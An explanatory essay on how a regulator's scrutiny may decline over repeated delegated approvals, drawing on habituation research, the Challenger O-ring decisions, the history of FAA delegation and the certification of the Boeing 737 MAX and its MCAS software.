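# Regulatory acclimatization through repeated delegated approvals

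## Delegated approval and what it would mean for a regulator to habituate

In safety regulation, delegation means that an agency authorises a private person or organisation, called a designee, to make findings on its behalf. Governments delegate much of the surveying of ships to private bodies in this way. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on designees for most of its certification of aircraft designs, individual aircraft and pilots. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Aviation Safety* (2004) that about 13,600 designees carried out 90 percent of the FAA's certification activities.

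An agency that delegates approvals sees the same firms' products pass many times, mostly without incident, and its staff may come to check each new one less closely than the last. Regulatory acclimatization is a decline in how closely an agency scrutinizes each approval as approvals accumulate, beyond what evidence of lower risk would justify. The last condition matters because lighter checks are often right, as when an applicant has earned trust through a tested record. The term is not standard. The glossary entry *Regulatory Drift* in the Regulation Body of Knowledge covers a related idea, but it describes a passive style of regulating that relies too heavily on the status quo, not a change from one approval to the next.

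### Why agencies delegate, and how a delegated approval works

The FAA says it delegates because it lacks the resources to keep up with an expanding industry, and because handing routine tasks to designees frees its own staff for safety-critical and novel questions. *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011), a report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG), accepted that FAA employees cannot personally oversee every facet of aviation. Another reason is expertise. Designees are working engineers, mechanics, doctors and pilots, and an engineer who has spent years on one kind of system will usually know it better than an official who meets it occasionally. GAO also credited the programmes with giving industry timely reviews.

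In the simplest case, a private doctor with FAA authority examines a pilot and decides whether the pilot meets the medical standard, and that finding stands as the FAA's own. Aircraft design works the same way, with more at stake. An engineer paid by the manufacturer reviews drawings, analyses or test results, finds that a part complies with a rule, and signs for the agency. In its history of the system, the FAA describes designees as surrogates whose work it oversees, and says it remains responsible for determining whether a design meets its safety requirements.

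An agency's scrutiny can decline if it keeps fewer findings for itself, reviews those it keeps less carefully, or audits its designees less often. A drop in auditing is the hardest for outsiders to see, because the certificates look the same. AIN's *GAO report urges better FAA oversight of designees* (2007) cites a GAO example in which some FAA inspectors had too much work to carry out the surveillance of designees that FAA policy required.

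### Habituation in individuals

In psychology, habituation is a decline in an individual's response to a repeated stimulus that is not caused by sensory or muscular fatigue. Richard Thompson and William Spencer listed nine characteristics of it in 1966, which Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* reproduces for students. A group of researchers met in August 2007 to revise the list. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009) changed only a few entries substantially and added a tenth, on habituation that lasts for hours, days or weeks.

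Four characteristics of habituation bear on regulators. Repeating a stimulus weakens the response, often steeply at first, until it levels off. If the stimulus stops for a while, the response at least partly recovers on its own. A different stimulus, usually a strong one, restores the response to the original stimulus, an effect called dishabituation. The decline is also at least partly specific to the stimulus, so a new stimulus of the same general kind still produces a stronger response.

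Experimenters use recovery and specificity to tell habituation from fatigue. *Mechanisms of plasticity in a Caenorhabditis elegans mechanosensory circuit*, a review of work on a worm that learns to ignore taps on its dish, reports that a novel or noxious stimulus quickly restores a habituated response, whereas only time relieves fatigue. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes the corresponding test in rats that could switch on a light at the front of their chamber. The rats did so less and less during a session, but when the experimenters moved the light to the rear after 30 minutes, responding rose above its baseline, which would not have happened if the rats had simply been tired.

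Habituation theories also specify where the effects of past exposure are stored. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) simulates one such theory, developed by the psychologist Allan Wagner, in which a stimulus corresponds to a large set of memory elements that are each inactive, active or temporarily spent. Presenting the stimulus activates 80 percent of the inactive elements. At every later moment, 10 percent of the active elements become spent, and only 2 percent of the spent ones become inactive again. If the stimulus is repeated 32 moments later, about half the elements are still unavailable, and the response peaks at about half its first height. To account for longer-lasting habituation, the model adds an association through which the surroundings come to predict the stimulus, and this prediction makes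 some of its elements unavailable before it arrives.

*Habituation as optimal filtering* treats habituation as a sensible way to decide whether a repeated disturbance is a threat. The plant *Mimosa* folds its leaflets when touched, which reduces photosynthesis, but reopens them in steady rain. A regulator is similarly right to ease its checks on a firm with a well-tested record.

### Where an agency could keep the memory

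Plants can habituate, so an agency's lack of nerves does not by itself rule out habituation. But an agency has no single continuous body that undergoes every repetition. Different officials may review successive applications, some of them retire, and the legislature changes the budget in between. Saying that an agency has habituated is an analogy, and it explains nothing until someone identifies how past approvals lower the scrutiny of the next application. There are three plausible mechanisms.

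Staff turnover is one way an agency can habituate even if none of its individual officials do. Officials who remember a stricter practice leave, and their successors take the level of scrutiny they find on arrival as normal. Diane Vaughan's *System Effects*, which compares the two accidents that destroyed NASA space shuttles, describes this process. Decisions that build on one another come to seem beyond question, and newcomers inherit them without challenging them. Those who do object may give way once they learn the reasoning and hear that this is how things are done.

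Familiarity with the firm is the candidate closest to habituation proper, because it occurs within one person. An official who has dealt with the same engineers for ten years, and seldom caught them in an error, stops asking some of the questions. The idea is plausible, but there is only poor laboratory evidence for the related claim that checkers overlook a decline if it is gradual enough. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman reported in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009) that people playing watchdogs criticised cheating less when it grew slowly than when it appeared all at once. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where co-authors account for the data behind their joint papers, that a direct replication had not confirmed the result and that he no longer stood by the paper. In a separate experiment, *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, auditors' judgments of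 executives' decisions did not depend on whether misreporting had grown in small steps. A theory of regulators based on familiarity would need evidence from working inspectors.

Workload can reduce scrutiny without any change in attitude, because the hours available for each application fall if applications grow faster than staff. In 1993 GAO's *Aircraft Certification* attributed the FAA's growing reliance on manufacturers to an "escalating workload", and found that FAA staff no longer approved test plans or analyses of hypothetical system failures. It also found that the manufacturers' expertise and commitment to safety had kept design-related problems to a minimum, which a defender of delegation could cite as evidence that the trust was earned. Delegation only partly relieves the workload, since the regulator must also supervise its designees. DOT OIG (2015) examined the FAA's programme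 for delegating to whole organisations after a government and industry group had urged the agency to expand it to help manage its workload. By then, a member of Congress had asked whether the FAA had the resources to oversee those organisations.

FAA unions have disputed the workload explanation. In the 2017 report *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”*, they told the agency's management that its statements about lacking the resources to stay involved were inaccurate. Workload corresponds to fatigue in the animal experiments, and an observer can easily mistake habituation for fatigue.

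### The Challenger O-rings

Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* is the best-known account of successive approvals shifting a standard. Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters for NASA in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch them.

A pressure test in 1977, before the space shuttle first flew, showed that its booster joints opened slightly under load, although the design called for them to close. That October, Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring, the worst such damage ever found in that type of joint on a recovered booster. The damage was not reported at the top-level review before the next flight. In December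 1982 Marshall formally accepted that the secondary O-ring could not be relied on as a backup, and the shuttle kept flying. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that as tests and flights confirmed the damage, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered "acceptable". Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, an organisation's gradual acceptance of a known departure from its own standard. When a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Later, the damage became so regular that the machine seemed to be behaving as predicted. Each decision to fly became the precedent for the next. Vaughan does not attribute this to recklessness. NASA's formal review before each launch was adversarial and open to all, but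 it never reversed the pattern and, in her words, "ratified it", because the senior reviewers depended on the project teams for their information.

That dependence carries over to delegated approval, where an agency also judges from evidence that the other side has prepared. But NASA was judging its own vehicle, and its engineers could see the damaged rings. Regulatory acclimatization doesn't require a known departure from a standard, because an agency can ease its checks while every product appears to comply. Vaughan also warns that people who start from a disaster notice the decisions that led towards it and overlook the mistakes that the same organisation avoided.

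### Four tests

The question of whether an agency has acclimatized breaks down into four narrower ones, and evidence from actual approvals can bear on each.

1. Did scrutiny per approval fall as approvals accumulated? Useful measures include staff hours per application, the share of findings the agency keeps, the number of questions it sends back, and how often it audits designees. Totals can mislead, since an agency may work as hard as ever while applications double. So can a change in the mix, if later applications cover smaller modifications that need less checking.

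2. Did it fall further than evidence of lower risk warranted? A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger. If every flight carried the same independent chance of disaster, 24 successes rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence, only a chance above about 12 percent per flight. The record weakens further when the agency has been checking less, because fewer checks find fewer faults. Evidence of lower risk has to come from tests that would have exposed a problem had there been one.

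3. Can orders from above or budget cuts explain the fall? If the legislature tells an agency to delegate, or removes the staff who did the checking, the agency is complying and has not acclimatized. Regulatory capture, the steering of regulation towards the industry's interests, is another rival explanation. These causes can be hard to separate. After Challenger NASA added safety staff, and later cut them under budget pressure from the White House and Congress. Vaughan reports that the run of successful missions had by then revived the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle, and this belief made the cuts seem reasonable. Foam debris, a problem with a history much like that of the O-rings, led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

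4. Did scrutiny recover after a break, an accident or a change of staff? The mechanisms predict different answers. Where familiarity with the firm has dulled an inspector, a replacement should look harder. Where newcomers inherit the prevailing standard, replacing the inspector should change little, and where workload is to blame, only more staff or fewer applications will help. Recovery after an accident is harder to read, because an accident is also new evidence of risk, and an agency that had never relaxed too far would tighten its checks as well. A quiet interval with no new evidence is a cleaner test, though rare. Repeated accidents offer another clue. In animals the restoring effect of an interruption shrinks each time the same one recurs, so an agency that behaved like them would tighten less after a second accident of a familiar kind than after the first.

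## How the FAA came to delegate most aircraft certification, 1958 to 2018

For decades, the FAA chose to delegate certification work under a law that allowed but did not require it. Congress instructed the agency to expand delegation much later, when manufacturers' employees already did most of the work.

### Type, production and airworthiness certificates

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of a design. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which rules apply, and the manufacturer then submits certification plans for showing that each part of the design meets them. Tests, analyses and inspections follow, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft. A new certificate usually takes five to eight years, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), written by a panel that the Secretary of Transportation appointed to review the FAA's certification process after two Boeing 737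 MAX crashes. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can often apply for an amended type certificate instead, and the original rules may still apply to the parts that the change does not affect.

A production certificate approves a manufacturer's system for building copies of the approved design. An airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft, identified by serial number, and confirms that it matches the design and is in a condition to fly safely.

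To get a type certificate, an applicant must show that the design complies with the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The FAA can delegate that finding. FAA policy, as GAO described it in 2004, barred designees from making rules, policing manufacturers and airlines, and issuing or changing type and production certificates. Designees could issue airworthiness certificates, and some companies could issue supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to an existing aircraft. The FAA must sign the type certificate itself, but designees may make nearly all the findings that support it. According to the Special Committee, the agency can choose how it finds compliance in all but a few areas, such as noise.

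### The power to delegate and its early use

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 created the FAA and let its Administrator delegate any aircraft certification work to manufacturers' qualified employees, or to supervised groups of them. The FAA's predecessor, the Civil Aeronautics Administration, had already used the same power. The Act didn't specify how much work to delegate, so the agency decided.

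The FAA delegated aircraft design certification mainly through designated engineering representatives, whom it appointed by name. They were often engineers on the manufacturer's payroll. Most individual designees held one-year appointments, so an FAA engineer had to at least look through each designee's file before renewing the appointment.

DOT OIG traces delegation to whole companies back to 1956. According to a 1973 GAO report to Congress on safety defects in light aircraft, the FAA began in 1965 to authorise light-aircraft manufacturers to run their own certification programmes. Makers of airliners could not apply. A manufacturer told the FAA's regional office which features of a new model were novel, and the office chose which tests to watch or perform. The company ran the remaining tests and certified the results. The FAA wanted to save manufacturers time and cut costs for both sides.

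GAO wrote the report because Jack Brooks, who chaired a House subcommittee, had heard that companies were abusing this authority. GAO found light aircraft that had gone into service with design weaknesses, and long delays in fixing them. One manufacturer learned in 1961 that some manoeuvres could starve an engine of fuel. The FAA first recorded the problem in 1965 and required warning placards in 1968. The manufacturer offered owners an optional modification kit in 1972. GAO recommended that FAA staff take part in all flight testing before certification.

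The GAO report is weak evidence that delegation caused the defects, because GAO had picked most of the aircraft for their poor handling, and the government had reviewed or helped test some of them itself. FAA officials told GAO that they had recently increased their involvement because aircraft technology and the rules were changing quickly. So at this stage the agency could still tighten its checks when products became less familiar.

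### From three-quarters to 95 percent

After an airliner crash killed 273 people in 1979, the Secretary of Transportation asked for a review of certification under the National Academy of Sciences. Its committee reported in 1980 that the delegation system was sound, but that FAA staff were falling so far behind the manufacturers' designees in technical competence that their oversight was becoming superficial. The system depends on the FAA staff's competence because, as the National Academies have described it, a small government staff must be able to ask the right questions and hold a much larger company to proper standards of design and proof.

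The FAA responded to more complex aircraft by delegating more of the certification work. GAO told Congress in October 1993 that the FAA had delegated 95 percent of the certification activities for the Boeing 747-400, which it approved in 1989. FAA staff estimated that the share had been 70 to 75 percent in the early 1980s.

As the FAA's share of certification work shrank, its staff probably also did less work on each aircraft. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees working on new transport aircraft rose from 3 to 11 for each FAA engineer or test pilot. These FAA employees also monitored aircraft already in service and helped write rules, and the agency ranked both duties above certification. The smaller share alone does not show a decline, because the total work per aircraft was growing. Boeing expected to submit twice as many test reports and analyses for its 777 as for the 747-400.

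| Year | Designees | FAA staff | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 299 | 89 | New transport aircraft designs |
| 1992 | 1,287 | 117 | New transport aircraft designs |
| 2004 | about 13,600 | about 4,100 | All 18 designee programmes, including pilot tests and medical examinations |
| 2015 | about 80 companies with an ODA | about 950 | Engineers and inspectors overseeing some 1,600 manufacturers |

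Only the figures for 1980 and 1992 are comparable. GAO's 90 percent figure from 2004 also cannot be compared with the 95 percent figure for the 747-400, because the 2004 figure includes every private doctor who examines pilots.

An internal study found that FAA engineers did not understand the 747-400's flight management system, which runs the navigation and monitors other systems, so they left approval of the whole system to Boeing's designees. They also delegated key analyses of ten other systems, including the brakes, that the agency had kept for itself on earlier projects. In this case the FAA delegated what its staff knew least about, whereas habituation would predict the lightest checks on whatever officials had seen most often. A good record on older systems could not justify delegating the unfamiliar ones.

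Staff turnover and workload fit these facts better. In 1987, 58 percent of the engineers in the Seattle branch that certified electrical, mechanical and software-related systems had at least six years of FAA certification experience. By April 1993, about 17 percent had that much. Engineers who wanted promotion had to leave the certification unit, and Boeing officials said that every project brought a new set of FAA staff to educate. Of the 12 engineers who approved aircraft software in Seattle and Los Angeles, only one had attended a software course in three years. An internal review warned in 1989 that the FAA had delegated as much as it could properly manage. The number of designees then grew by about 90 a year, while the number of certification staff grew by 3 a year.

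A defender of delegation could point to the aircraft's safety record, though that record covers past designs and is weak evidence about a new kind of system. From 1983 to 1992, investigators identified the cause of 122 accidents that destroyed a commercial jet. Flight crew errors caused 84 of them, and failures of design, systems or structure caused 16. GAO doubted how much FAA staff had contributed to this record. In 1991 a Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand, killing 223 people, after a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft on landing, deployed in flight. The Thai investigators judged that Boeing and the FAA had not adequately considered that failure during design and certification.

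The FAA responded to GAO's criticism. According to GAO, the FAA issued guidance in 1995 and 1996 that listed functions its own staff must carry out and standardised the supervision of designees. It also concluded that it needed 18 in-house specialists in advanced technologies. By July 1996 it had hired two more.

### The company as designee

In January 2004 the FAA proposed to replace its various forms of company delegation with a single one, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The proposal was partly a response to Congress, which in 2003 had ordered the agency to plan for certified design organisations, companies that would approve their own designs under a certificate rather than as designees. But the FAA itself chose to adopt the ODA rule in 2005 and to require every delegated organisation to convert by November 2009. Boeing received its ODA that year.

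Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the company holds the authority. It trains and supervises the employees who make findings for the FAA, now called unit members, under a procedures manual that the agency approves. Instead of overseeing each person, FAA engineers were to judge whether the company's system worked and keep their direct attention for novel or risky projects. Some commenters on the proposal warned that FAA oversight would become less specific and less technical, and that safety would suffer over time, while others expected oversight to improve. Supervision had gaps under the earlier system too. GAO found in 2004 that FAA headquarters had evaluated only 6 of its 18 designee programmes in seven years, although GAO found no systematic safety problems as a result.

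### What the inspector general found

DOT OIG first audited the new programme in June 2011. It concluded that the FAA needed to monitor ODA personnel better and train its own engineers, including on the programme's new enforcement rules. Four years later, most of the relevant staff had taken the enforcement training, but FAA officials said some oversight teams still believed they could not impose penalties.

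The follow-up audit, *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), examined the FAA offices that oversaw six manufacturers, including Boeing. The FAA used a computer model to estimate how many people it needed, but the model used the average time spent on an ODA, regardless of the company's size. It also left out the largest oversight office, which had about 40 people and dealt only with Boeing, so the FAA did not know whether that office had enough staff. Team leaders at four of the six offices were worried about staffing and had a backlog of projects awaiting approval.

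FAA teams worked through an 18-item checklist each year and audited each company every two years, but neither process directed them to the greatest risks. Of 123 findings from the audits at five companies, about half were minor, such as a company's use of its marketing name on a technical document. At one company, the removal of some informal notes from a project folder took more than a year to settle. In fiscal year 2014, 70 of 159 inspectors and engineers did not complete the minimum number of inspections. One inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people who worked on the FAA's behalf, reviewed 9 of them. The auditors' statistician estimated that an adequate sample was almost 60.

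The FAA gave suppliers even less attention. It checked 16 of the six companies' 411 unit members at suppliers' sites. All 16 were in the United States, although 101 of the 411 worked abroad. The agency reviewed none of the unit members at a firm that built fuselages. Four of the companies' own audits had recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure, but FAA offices differed in how much they used such reports.

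Most of this evidence covers a year or two, so it cannot show that scrutiny had fallen since the programme began. Part of the thin coverage was deliberate, because the ODA rule had made companies responsible for checking individuals, but the FAA had not yet built the system-level oversight meant to replace its own checks. The inspector who reviewed nine people blamed limited resources and travel, and other staff had misunderstood the minimum requirement. These are signs of workload and poor guidance, and the audit offers little evidence that inspectors had grown too trusting.

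The FAA accepted six of the nine recommendations outright and set deadlines for them. The last deadline, March 2017, was for tools to target oversight by risk. The FAA accepted the other three in part and proposed new wording. In one, it proposed replacing guidance on sampling ODA personnel with guidance on reviewing "certification functions". DOT OIG refused to treat those three as resolved. The FAA also wrote in its reply that industry growth required it to delegate more and more oversight functions.

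### What Congress ordered in 2012 and 2018

The FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 ordered a review of the certification process, which led the government and industry group to call that May for expanding the ODA programme. The group complained that manufacturers were missing out on the savings ODA had promised because the FAA was moving too slowly to overseeing companies' systems. Three years later, an audit faulted the FAA's supervision of the work it had already delegated. The group's advice and the audit were compatible in principle, since better oversight of companies' systems would free staff for novel designs, but the agency was expanding delegation before it had the tools to supervise it.

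The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, signed on 5 October, went further. It made "full utilization" of delegation an objective for the FAA's certification work and required the agency to delegate every function listed in an ODA holder's approved manual, unless a later inspection or investigation showed that safety and the public interest required a limit. Delegation had been the FAA's choice under the 1958 Act, but the agency now needed grounds to keep a function. A fall in scrutiny after that date could simply mean that the FAA was following the law, but the 2018 Act cannot explain the decline of the 1980s or the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX in March 2017. The first 737 MAX crash came 24 days after the signing, and Congress changed direction with a reform law in 2020.

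### The case for delegation

Manufacturers have argued since the 1970s that delegation spares taxpayers the cost of duplicate testing and gets improvements to market sooner. They also say it puts responsibility for a design with the people who made it. Some told GAO in 1973 that direct FAA involvement would not have led them to fix their defects any sooner. Boeing told GAO in 2004 that designees shortened certification and let the company use its staff more flexibly, which could reduce costs. Of the 62 aviation experts GAO surveyed then, 46 rated access to industry's technical knowledge a great or very great strength of the designee programmes. AVweb reported that at a later House hearing, Boeing's John Hamilton thanked the FAA for delegating more, and an executive of the manufacturer Textron Aviation asked for further delegation.

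The FAA's workload supports the case for delegation. From 2013 to 2017 its certification service issued more than 4,000 supplemental type certificates and over 10,000 approvals for parts manufacturers, while also monitoring the safety of every American-designed aircraft in service. The Special Committee endorsed the principle that the FAA should set its involvement by risk and delegate more to a company whose compliance systems have earned its confidence. The weakness of this approach is that the FAA often relies on what the applicant discloses early in a project to decide where the risks lie.

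The Special Committee found the certification system effective, citing a fall in U.S. deaths per 100 million airline passengers from 80.9 in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation by majority staff of the House transportation committee, was far harsher and attributed the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" of Boeing to regulatory capture. The two inquiries had different tasks. The Special Committee described its work as collaborative and did not investigate the two MAX crashes. Its accident figure also cannot include them. Both crashes fell within fiscal year 2019 (October 2018 to September 2019) and killed 346 people, but with about a billion passengers a year, a rate of 0.6 amounts to about six deaths. The American rate leaves out the crashes because the airlines were foreign, even though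 the FAA had certified the aircraft.

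## The 737 MAX: how the FAA's share of the work shrank

In January 2012 Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX, a new version of a short-haul airliner that the FAA had first approved in 1967. The FAA issued the certificate in March 2017. At the start the agency kept most of the certification plans for its own engineers. By 2016 it had passed most of them to Boeing's ODA, including those covering MCAS, the flight control software that contributed to both crashes. Later official inquiries disagree about whether the FAA delegated the plans because it trusted the design, lacked the staff to check it, or didn't know what Boeing had changed.

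The Special Committee lists the main steps of the programme.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2012 | Boeing applies for an amended type certificate |
| November 2013 | Master certification plan in place |
| February 2014 | Boeing and the FAA settle which rules apply |
| January 2016 | Boeing starts its certification flight tests |
| November 2016 | The FAA accepts the detailed certification plans |
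| February 2017 | The FAA finishes its own flight tests and decides what training pilots need |
| March 2017 | The FAA issues the amended type certificate |

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, dated the application to 30 June 2012 in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The difference matters little, because the FAA started from the rules in force on 27 January 2012.

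### From 38 to 87 percent

Boeing and the FAA agreed on 93 certification plans. The FAA first kept 58 of them (62 percent) and let Boeing's ODA manage the other 35. It also kept 67 of the 129 plans for certification flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the share initially delegated at about 40 percent, which is consistent with 35 of 93.

DOT OIG reported a much higher share in February 2021. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the auditors found that the FAA had delegated 87 percent of the certification work by 2016, including the flight control and stabilizer plans that covered MCAS. The two counts are compatible because they describe different dates. If the programme still had about 93 plans in 2016, Boeing's ODA managed about 81 of them and the FAA about 12, so about 46 plans had moved from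 the FAA to the ODA. That number is approximate because the total may have changed.

When the FAA delegated a certification plan, Boeing's unit members (then called authorized representatives) could approve the plan itself as well as the results. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not examine every ODA, but it saw little sign that the FAA let other companies accept their own certification plans. Boeing therefore seems to have had unusually wide authority from the outset.

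The FAA decided how much of the checking to keep by weighing how critical each rule was, how the existing 737 had performed in service, and how well Boeing had done on earlier work. Past approvals therefore counted directly towards lighter checks on the MAX, which is reasonable if the record is relevant to the parts that are new. Aviation authorities elsewhere have published criteria for choosing which items their own staff should see, such as criticality, novelty and past experience, but the joint panel could not tell how the FAA chose.

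The Special Committee considered the later transfers typical of a large project. It said the FAA delegated more as it "grew more comfortable with the design and direction of the testing program". A manager in the FAA's Boeing office gave a different reason for the most important transfer, telling DOT OIG that the agency delegated MCAS because resources were limited and the schedule was tight. This account comes from *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls*, a white paper by Dostert, an FAA engineer who thinks the delegation system has failed.

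The transfers might have reflected earned trust if the engineers were satisfied by what they had seen, but if they had run out of time, the agency was giving up work it would otherwise have done. Neither explanation amounts to regulatory acclimatization, because the transfers took place within a single project. Showing acclimatization would require comparing the MAX with the 737-800 or the 787 at the same stage. The nearest available figure, GAO's 95 percent for the 747-400 in 1989, is a share of certification activities, while the MAX figures are shares of plans. It gives no reason to think the FAA kept less of the work on the MAX than on the 747-400.

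### An amendment to a 1967 certificate

For the MAX, Boeing asked the FAA to amend an existing type certificate instead of applying for a new one. The agency had issued that certificate for the first 737 in 1967 and had extended it to each later model. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted the MAX as the 12th derivative of the original aircraft. Long chains of amendments are normal, and the certificate for the Airbus A319, A320 and A321 has 43 amendments.

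Under the Changed Product Rule, the FAA first decides whether changes to an aircraft are large enough to require a new certificate. Its guidance focused on large structural changes and did not treat new software or a new role for the crew as "substantial". The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a derivative.

The manufacturer then identifies what has changed. Boeing listed 12 significant changes, including more powerful engines, a longer nose landing gear and electronically controlled spoilers. MCAS came under the eleventh, "system revisions". The changed parts, and any parts they affected, had to meet the rules in force when Boeing applied, while the rest of the aircraft could keep its earlier approval. Even for a changed part, a manufacturer can ask to use an older rule by showing that the latest one would add little to safety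 or would be impractical.

This procedure left the MAX with a cockpit alerting system that did not meet every part of the current rule on warning crews. Dostert reports that Boeing argued that complying with the updated cockpit standards was impractical, although its own justification included three fatal accidents in which cockpit indications had played a part. The FAA and Boeing also agreed that the project involved no significant change in flight deck design.

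The omission of the sensors that measure angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was more serious. Boeing had not changed them since the previous generation of 737, and none of the changes to the MAX affected them, so the review of changes did not cover them, even though MCAS acted on their measurements. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded on preliminary evidence that both accidents appeared to involve an interaction between the sensors and MCAS. The rule required Boeing and the FAA to consider what each change would affect, and the panel recommended that they also consider any other parts of the aircraft that could affect the changed system.

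The Special Committee asked a wide range of stakeholders whether a new type certificate would have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and all said no. A new certificate would have required the FAA to reapprove many parts that had flown safely for years on the 737-800. That answer is persuasive for parts that do the same job as before, but the angle-of-attack sensors were existing parts with a new job. The Committee still wanted more attention to how changed and unchanged parts work together and to the effect of many changes over time. The joint panel agreed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rule. It judged that the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, how systems fit together, or human factors (how people perceive and respond to the machine).

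The amended certificate therefore lets past approvals reduce scrutiny of the next aircraft even if no official becomes complacent, because the rule itself waives some checks. Whether it waives too many depends on whether an unchanged part's service record still applies once other parts begin to rely on that part.

### How MCAS grew

The MAX had larger engines, mounted in a new position, which changed its handling at high angles of attack. Without correction, the aircraft risked failing the FAA's maneuvering requirements. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot then had to pull harder on the control column, which made the aircraft feel more like its predecessors. The software ran only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

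Boeing described MCAS as an extension of the speed trim system, which already moved the stabilizer on the 737-800. The Special Committee credited the existing flight control system with 200 million flight hours of safe operation. Those hours gave good evidence about the old function but very little about a new one. An earlier version of MCAS had flown on Boeing's 767 tanker, but the joint panel found the MAX version different enough to count as novel.

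Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed wind-up turns, in which the pilot steadily tightens the turn. The joint panel reviewed that function in normal operation and had no concerns. During flight tests, however, Boeing found the aircraft's behaviour near a low-speed stall unacceptable with the speed trim system alone. It extended MCAS to low speeds and to ordinary flight, without the extra load of a tight turn. Dostert writes that this quadrupled the system's authority, the amount by which it could move the stabilizer. Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint panel, said the change turned a "relatively benign" system into a much more aggressive one.

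The safety analysis rested on assumptions that suited the earlier version better, including one about how quickly pilots would respond. FAA guidance for test flights often assumes that a pilot takes one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would travel a little over one degree, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance. Unlike test pilots, airline pilots on a routine flight do not know which fault is coming, and a NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer response times even for events they expected.

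In another test, Boeing had to show that the aircraft stayed controllable after three seconds of unwanted stabilizer movement. Boeing used the ordinary trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, which moves the stabilizer 0.6 degrees in that time. The faster MCAS rate would have moved it about 0.8 degrees.

A second assumption made the probability of a dangerous failure look lower. Boeing classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no higher than one in ten million (10⁻⁷). The analysis multiplied the chance of the system failing by a one-in-a-thousand (10⁻³) chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres at the time. The system itself could therefore have a failure probability as high as one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴) and still meet the limit. The joint panel said that this was not a standard way to show compliance.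 In its view, the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests and did not belong in the failure calculation.

Boeing and the FAA also judged that an MCAS malfunction would look to pilots like a runaway stabilizer, which pilots already had training and a checklist to handle. They rated the MCAS malfunction as the less hazardous of the two. FAA rules did not require tests of MCAS that combined mechanical failure with human error, and nobody designed such tests because Boeing had not flagged MCAS as needing extra scrutiny of its effect on crews.

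### Who knew about the change

After enlarging MCAS, Boeing did not update the certification plans or some of the accompanying safety documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that neither the plans nor the preliminary safety assessment described the extension to low speeds. Many of the MAX documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was spread across several documents. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, around the time it cleared the aircraft for certification testing, which was too late to influence the design. The detailed assumptions remained in Boeing's internal papers.

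The Department of Transportation OIG (2020) compiled a timeline of the programme, starting with the January 2012 application. Citing that report, AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the changes to MCAS, including its much greater power to lower the nose. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) adds that Boeing did not report the scope of the changes or their potential effect on safety.

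According to Courthouse News, FAA staff who took part in flight testing had heard about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not. Both Boeing and the FAA exercised MCAS in their certification flights. According to the joint panel, information about the system reached disconnected groups in fragments, and few people could piece it together. The FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of MCAS either, because the description of it had been removed from the draft manual for flight crews. At Boeing, the chief project engineer for the MAX approved MCAS without fully understanding it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

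The FAA at first kept responsibility for the MCAS system safety documents, then delegated it. The Special Committee stressed that the agency delegated the flight controls only after several years of design review. But most of those years came before the flight tests, when the engineers were reviewing the milder version of MCAS. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, dates the certification work in which the FAA missed the flaws to 2015 and 2016, when both the transfers and the redesign were under way. Whichever came first, the FAA's confidence in MCAS was based on documents that left out the more powerful version.

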